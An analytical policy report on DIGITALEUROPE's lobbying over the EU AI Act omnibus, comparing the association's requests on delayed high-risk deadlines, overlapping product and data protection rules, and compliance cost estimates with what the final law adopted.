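The wider campaign for a delay became public a month after DIGITALEUROPE's paper. On 3 July 2025 the heads of nearly 50 large European companies asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" on parts of the Act, including the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They warned that unclear and overlapping rules could threaten Europe's position in the global AI race, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*.

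Six days later, 43 associations, including the digital rights network EDRi and the consumer organisation BEUC, urged three commissioners not to delay or reopen the Act. They saw no credible evidence that deregulation was necessary or would work, according to Stieffatre in *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*. They argued that even limited changes could weaken fundamental rights and make the law less certain. The argument about legal certainty deserved more attention than it got, because a company that had already spent money preparing for August 2026 had reason to resent a late change, especially if its competitors had waited.

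In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, joined the calls for a pause. The Commission still refused. Yvo Volman, its director for data, told members of Parliament that an "overall moratorium" was "not on the table", as Kroet reported in *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*.

Two months later, on 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules. The proposal stopped short of the general pause Volman had ruled out, since it left the bans and the rules for general-purpose models in force. But the high-risk rules are the largest part of the Act, and delaying them was much of what the company heads had wanted.

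According to Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing for Parliament's research service, the proposal would have applied the requirements to Annex III systems six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, and to Annex I products 12 months after. The latest possible dates were 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, even if the standards were not ready. The proposal adopted DIGITALEUROPE's idea of linking the law to the standards, but it gave the Commission control over the start and limited the delay.

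Industry groups disagreed about whether the date the rules applied should depend on standards. Connect Europe and GSMA, which represent telecoms companies, wanted the rules to apply a year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, a technology association, preferred fixed dates. DIGITALEUROPE at first sided with the telecoms groups, but in February 2026 it called for December 2027 and August 2028 as the default dates. It still considered the link to standards "conceptually sound", but objected that companies could not plan around a date that depended on the Commission's judgement, particularly if they might get only six months' notice.

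### Why DIGITALEUROPE wanted to split the omnibus

The omnibus combined the delay with changes to the Act's substance. Parliament and Council therefore had to finish both before 2 August 2026, when the old requirements would otherwise start to apply. DIGITALEUROPE thought this deadline would push them to accept the Commission's modest reforms without proper debate. It noted that EU laws took an average of about 20 months to negotiate in the 2019 to 2024 parliamentary term, and that the AI Act had taken 39 months from proposal to publication.

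On 16 February 2026, DIGITALEUROPE therefore urged them to request a separate proposal for the delay, which they could pass quickly, and to take their time over the rest. Bonefeld-Dahl warned in its press release that rushing would "freeze unresolved problems for years".

The idea made sense in principle but came too late. Only the Commission could make the new proposal, and Parliament and Council would then have had to adopt it within five and a half months while already working on the existing one. The Council settled its negotiating position on the whole package on 13 March, and Parliament's two lead committees adopted theirs five days later. Neither institution appears to have explained publicly why it did not split the text. They may also have seen that the urgency of the delay was helping the other changes pass. Once the delay was secured, opponents of those changes would have had less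 reason to compromise, so a split could have hurt DIGITALEUROPE's own cause.

itcko's *EU AI Omnibus* dates the political agreement between Parliament and Council to 7 May. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The final text moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, one of DIGITALEUROPE's main demands, although the association had feared that haste would rule out substantive change.

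### The final dates

The European Parliament and Council replaced the Commission's movable dates with fixed ones. They cited the late standards, missing guidance and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons.

| Rules | Original date | Commission proposal, November 2025 | DIGITALEUROPE, February 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 August 2026 | Six months after tools are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
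| High-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after tools are ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | Six extra months | 12 extra months | 2 December 2026 |

DIGITALEUROPE got exactly the high-risk dates it had asked for in February, but less than it wanted on transparency. Providers of generative AI must mark the audio, images, video and text their systems produce, so that others can detect that AI made them. DIGITALEUROPE had asked for 12 more months for this duty and the Act's other transparency duties, such as those of companies that publish deepfakes. Parliament and Council gave four more months, until 2 December 2026, only for marking and only for systems already on the market.

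On the same day, a new ban took effect on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery sector's own law so that they apply by 2 August 2028. It must also publish guidelines on combining the Act with product laws by 1 August 2027, and guidance on monitoring systems after sale by 2 September 2027. Notified bodies that already work under the product laws in Section A have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the Act.

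Fixed dates help companies plan, but they leave providers with the risk of further delays to the standards. If the Commission cites the cybersecurity standard in April 2027, providers of Annex III systems will have less than eight months to apply it, not the 12 that DIGITALEUROPE considered necessary. If JTC 21 doesn't finish the standard until 2028, these providers will have to comply without it.

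### Systems already on the market

The Act already exempted high-risk systems that were on the market before the requirements began to apply, unless their design later changed significantly. In June 2025 DIGITALEUROPE asked to extend this exemption to the transparency duties and the rules for general-purpose models, except the copyright rules. It warned that companies might otherwise withdraw older models because compliance would cost more than the models were worth. Parliament and the Council did not grant this wider exemption.

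The final omnibus settled what counts as a system already on the market. EU product law normally applies to each unit separately, so a scanner made after the starting date would have to comply even if identical ones were already in hospitals. Under the omnibus, the exemption covers the whole type and model once a single unit has lawfully gone on sale. This rule remains in a recital, as in the Commission's proposal. DIGITALEUROPE had welcomed the approach but wanted it in an article of the Act, because a recital only helps to interpret the law.

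Because of this exemption, the delay gives companies more than 16 extra months. A vendor that launches a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 can still sell it to private employers in 2031 without meeting the high-risk requirements, provided that the design has not changed significantly. Under the original timetable, only tools launched before August 2026 would have been exempt. Few vendors leave AI software unchanged for four years, so much will depend on which updates count as significant. DIGITALEUROPE wanted limited updates not to count. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, so a ranking tool made for state job centres will lose the exemption even if nobody changes it.

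## Which duties did DIGITALEUROPE call duplicative or too costly?

DIGITALEUROPE thought a delay would achieve little if companies then had to prove the same things twice. Its main complaint was about products already covered by their own safety laws. It also objected to duties that overlap with data protection and cybersecurity law. Most of the cost figures it used to support these complaints go back to a single 2021 study.

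### One device, two laws

Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in chest scans. The software is a medical device, so the EU's medical devices law requires a notified body to check it before it is sold. Because of this required outside check, the AI Act treats the software as high-risk.

Medical devices are in Section A of Annex I, so both laws apply directly. The company goes through a single approval procedure under the medical devices law, but the notified body also checks the AI Act's requirements, including that the training scans were representative of the patients, that the software keeps logs and that a radiologist can overrule it. The company can add the AI risks to its existing risk and quality systems. The hospital, as deployer, has duties too, such as assigning competent staff to oversee the software.

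Under Section B, the notified body would check the software against the medical devices law alone. The company would follow that law as it stands until the Commission added AI requirements to it.

### Should every product move to Section B?

In June 2025 DIGITALEUROPE proposed treating all Annex I products this way, with the Commission adding AI requirements "when necessary". It argued that new AI standards might conflict with those manufacturers already follow, and that too few notified bodies would be available. According to TEAM-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, only about 20 of 44 planned to seek designation under the AI Act. A manufacturer whose notified body was not designated would have to find one that was, and queues at the designated bodies would grow.

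The shortage was a good reason to simplify designation, but a weaker reason to move medical devices to Section B. The move would remove the second designation but would not increase the number of people who can assess AI. The figure also reflected intentions at a time when the designation process was still unclear.

DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), which had 48 signatories, repeated the request in March and complained of a "double or even triple layer of regulation". The European Parliament and Council replied in a recital of the final omnibus that the AI Act complements the product laws without duplicating them, because it deals with risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and attacks on the model.

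Another problem was that the words "when necessary" would have allowed the Commission to leave a sector without any AI requirements. DIGITALEUROPE also demanded maximum harmonisation, which would have stopped sector rules from going further than the Act.

In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026) replied that these sectors had shown "no red flags" so far. She described an unnamed manufacturer whose production kept stopping at night because animals triggered the safety light barriers. The company developed an AI camera to distinguish animals from people, then abandoned it after assessing the Act's requirements. Abandoning a useful product is a real loss, but this one would need careful testing because it could leave a dangerous machine running if it mistook a crouching worker for an animal.

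The Commission had accepted part of the industry's case in December 2025, when it proposed moving medical devices to Section B in a separate health bill. DIGITALEUROPE asked for machinery and radio equipment to be moved too. In the omnibus, Parliament and Council instead moved machinery and left medical devices in Section A. It is unconfirmed whether they have since adopted the health bill's change for medical devices.

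DIGITALEUROPE had proposed a discretionary system for machinery makers. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the machinery law that reflect the Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. The protection must be consistent with the Act's. The list does not include deployers' duties, so a factory using an AI-controlled press may have fewer AI-specific duties than a hospital using the scan software, unless other laws add some.

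Products that stay in Section A may get some relief. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where it can limit the Act's requirements because a product law already gives equal protection. The omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component. AI used only for convenience, performance or quality control no longer counts as one unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A product also doesn't become high-risk merely because it needs an outside check for radio interference. The narrower definition partly addresses DIGITALEUROPE's complaint that some participants in discussions about radio equipment and toys were wrongly treating AI cybersecurity tools as safety components.

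### Overlap with data protection and cybersecurity law

DIGITALEUROPE wanted the data protection impact assessment, which is often required by the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to replace the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment because the two cover similar concerns. Article 27 of the AI Act requires the fundamental rights assessment from certain deployers of high-risk systems: public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A bank, for example, must assess how an AI system could affect people's fundamental rights before using it to decide who gets a loan. DIGITALEUROPE's June 2025 paper wrongly said that Article 27 puts this duty on providers, the companies that sell the systems.

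The strongest objection to the request is that a bank can handle personal data properly and still refuse loans unfairly. A data protection assessment starts from the data, while a fundamental rights assessment covers which groups the system could harm and what the bank will do if it does. The two may still share much of their text, so DIGITALEUROPE's fallback proposal of February 2026, a single combined assessment, was more convincing. Parliament and Council kept the two separate but let the deployer refer to the data protection assessment or copy relevant parts of it.

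DIGITALEUROPE also wanted to abolish the EU database of high-risk systems and the national databases for critical infrastructure. It warned that a central list of sensitive uses would attract attackers, and thought that registering exempt systems would make people believe the high-risk duties applied to those systems. But without a register, an authority might never learn that a provider had declared its system exempt. Parliament and Council therefore rejected the Commission's proposal to end registration for exempt systems. They removed two entries from the form, including the short summary of why the provider considers its system exempt, which makes the register less useful to outsiders, who would want to read those reasons.

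DIGITALEUROPE's request on incident reporting was more modest. If hackers break into a hospital's AI system and steal patient data, the companies involved may have to report the same event under the AI Act, the GDPR and cybersecurity law. DIGITALEUROPE wanted them to use the single entry point that the Commission had proposed for cyber and data incidents. But many AI incidents involve no breach. If a hospital's scan software starts missing tumours, the report has to reach people who understand medical devices, and a portal built for cyberattacks might slow it down. The AI omnibus did not adopt the idea and instead requires providers supervised by the AI Office to report serious incidents to that office.

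Authorities can also demand a system's source code, the instructions its programmers wrote. DIGITALEUROPE wanted to delete this power, arguing that authorities could not keep the code safe and that the EU's trade agreement with Japan prohibits forced disclosure. It could have added that source code often reveals little about a trained model, whose behaviour depends largely on its data and numerical weights. But for high-risk systems, authorities can use the power only when documents and tests are not enough. Without it, an authority that suspected a hidden fault would depend on the company's account. Parliament and Council kept the power and extended it to the AI Office for the systems it supervises.

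DIGITALEUROPE had a better case on sensitive data. A vendor can hardly tell whether its CV-ranking tool disadvantages an ethnic minority without knowing which applicants belong to that minority. The Act allows vendors to use such data for this purpose only where "strictly necessary", and they must delete it once the bias is corrected. DIGITALEUROPE wanted a looser test and permission to keep the data, since bias can return. That would risk companies holding records of people's ethnicity or health for years. Parliament and Council extended the permission to use sensitive data to deployers and to AI that is not high-risk, but kept the strict test and the duty to delete.

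### Where the cost figures come from

The joint statement of March 2026 said a small or medium-sized firm developing a high-risk system could face initial costs of up to €319,000, plus up to €150,000 a year. It also gave a higher estimate of €600,000 for initial costs and said small firms could lose 30 to 40% of their profits.

The statement attributed the €319,000 figure to the Commission's impact assessment. A day later, Bonefeld-Dahl rounded it to €320,000 and, probably correctly, attributed it to the study commissioned to support that assessment. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, warn against confusing the two documents, because the Commission left out some of the study's costs, including the cost of a quality management system. Commission staff said that most companies making AI already had such a system, according to ITIF's *The Fight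 to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021).

The study's figures rest largely on one case. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed an expert at Philips, who described a firm with 100 employees launching one medical device. Without an existing quality system, the firm would pay:

- €80,000 to €160,000 to set one up
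- up to €65,100 for a notified body to audit it
- €30,000 for an information security system, and €32,550 to have it audited
- €13,000 to €37,500 to document the product and have the documents reviewed
- about €4,900 for training, paperwork and a copy of the standard.

These add up to between €193,000, without the security audit, and about €330,000. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), by CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the study, gives the same range and puts maintenance at €71,400 a year. The €319,000 figure is near the top of the range and the €150,000 figure is about twice the maintenance cost, but the exact origin of both is unconfirmed.

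A firm that already has a quality system would pay about €5,300 to upgrade it, so its total bill would be at most about €175,000, even if it had to build the security system from scratch. Nearly half of the highest estimate therefore depends on assuming that the firm has no quality system. This matters here because the joint statement was mainly about regulated manufacturers, and established medical device companies generally have quality systems. But the study's estimates assume staff time costs €32 an hour, which most of the experts consulted considered too low for AI specialists.

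The €600,000 comes from a 2025 study for the German AI Association. Bonefeld-Dahl's article broke it down into €300,000 in annual operating costs, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. Calling this an initial cost is misleading, because at least half recurs every year. She then added up to €150,000 a year "on top of that", which probably counts some running costs twice.

The article gives no source for the €31 billion in her headline, but the figure matches a 2021 estimate by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, also estimated that a small business could pay up to €400,000, or about 40% of its profits. CEPS objected that he had applied a 17% compliance cost to all spending on AI, although the study assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk. Even for those systems, the full 17%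 applied only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements. Correcting the first error alone would reduce the total to roughly €3 billion over five years. Mueller answered that the debate depended on how many systems would be high-risk, which was a fair point but does not justify counting all of them as high-risk.

Mueller's €400,000 figure was probably CEPS's highest initial cost plus one year of maintenance. He applied it to a small business, but an EU official told Tech Monitor that it was the maximum for a 100-person firm starting from scratch.

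### What would a 50-person firm pay?

Bonefeld-Dahl's example was a company with 50 workers. If it has a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%, the average that ISACA's *The Potential Impact of the European Commission’s Proposed AI Act on SMEs* assumes for such firms, it earns €1 million a year. The estimates would then take the following shares of one year's profit:

| Estimate | Cost | Share of profit |
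|---|---|---|
| Renda and colleagues, highest cost with a quality system | €175,000 | 17% |
| Renda and colleagues, highest cost without one | €330,000 | 33% |
| Mueller | €400,000 | 40% |
| DIGITALEUROPE, higher estimate | €600,000 | 60% |

The 30 to 40% range fits the middle two rows, but the joint statement applied it to the €600,000 figure. Most of the cost in the first two rows falls in the first year, after which maintenance at €71,400 would take about 7% of profit. The burden is still serious, because all the percentages would double if the firm had half the turnover and the same margin, and many startups have no profit.

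Cost estimates depend at least as much on the method as on the firm. Intellera (2022) calculated costs for a model company under four scenarios, ranging from €229,000 to almost €4 million. The lowest estimate is for a scenario in which the company gets help from European Digital Innovation Hubs, which support smaller companies.

The omnibus now lets small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies meet parts of the quality system requirement, the largest item on the list, in a simplified way. Previously, only microenterprises could do this. How much firms save will depend on guidelines that the Commission must write.

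DIGITALEUROPE's estimates suggest that the Act is a small part of the wider regulatory burden. Bonefeld-Dahl put its cost at €3.3 billion a year, about half of what her headline implies, and the cost of cybersecurity regulation at €60.2 billion. An interview study, *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), likewise recommends untangling overlapping laws through a more sector-specific approach. But it also recommends closing loopholes and says that simplification should not mean deregulation. The study therefore supports DIGITALEUROPE's case against duplication more than its case for deleting safeguards.

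### The AI Liability Directive

The AI Act sets rules for companies to prevent harm but does not provide compensation for it. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people sue when an AI system harmed them through someone's fault. Normally a claimant has to prove the fault, the damage and the link between them, which is hard when the evidence is inside a company's software.

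The directive would have let a court order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system if the claim was plausible. If the claimant proved a relevant fault, the court could also have presumed that the fault caused the system's harmful output, unless the company showed otherwise. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage.

In January 2025, industry groups asked the Commission to drop the proposal, arguing that the revised Product Liability Directive was enough. It is unconfirmed whether DIGITALEUROPE signed their statement. The revised directive covers software, does not require proof of fault, and has its own rules on disclosure and presumptions. The industry's argument is strong in the case of a patient injured by defective scan software.

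The argument that the proposed AI Liability Directive duplicates product liability law is much weaker for someone whom a CV-ranking tool rejects because of her ethnicity. Product liability covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination by itself. She would have to rely on other laws, and the rules for proving fault would still differ among 27 national systems. Companies that sell across the EU face the same differences, the kind of fragmentation DIGITALEUROPE usually opposes. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it saw no prospect of agreement.

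### What the omnibus changed

In several smaller requests, DIGITALEUROPE asked that companies that successfully test a system in a regulatory sandbox receive a presumption of conformity, which would have given them some of the protection Di Felice had called for in 2022. It also wanted to end the CE mark for high-risk AI, because the mark was designed for physical products, and to stop national authorities from imposing extra measures on systems that already comply with the Act. The table compares its main requests with the final law.

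| DIGITALEUROPE's request | Result in the AI omnibus |
|---|---|
| Move all Annex I products to Section B | Only machinery moved |
| Replace fundamental rights assessments with data protection ones | Both remain, but one may refer to or include parts of the other |
| Abolish registration | Kept, with a shorter form for exempt systems |
| Report AI incidents through the single entry point | Not adopted |
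| End access to source code | Kept and extended to the AI Office |
| Loosen the rules on sensitive data for correcting bias | More companies may use the data, under the same strict conditions |
| Drop the compulsory template for monitoring after sale | Replaced by guidance with a voluntary template |
| Presume conformity after a successful sandbox test | Not adopted |
| Remove the CE mark for high-risk AI | Kept |
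| End national powers over systems that comply but still pose a risk | Kept |
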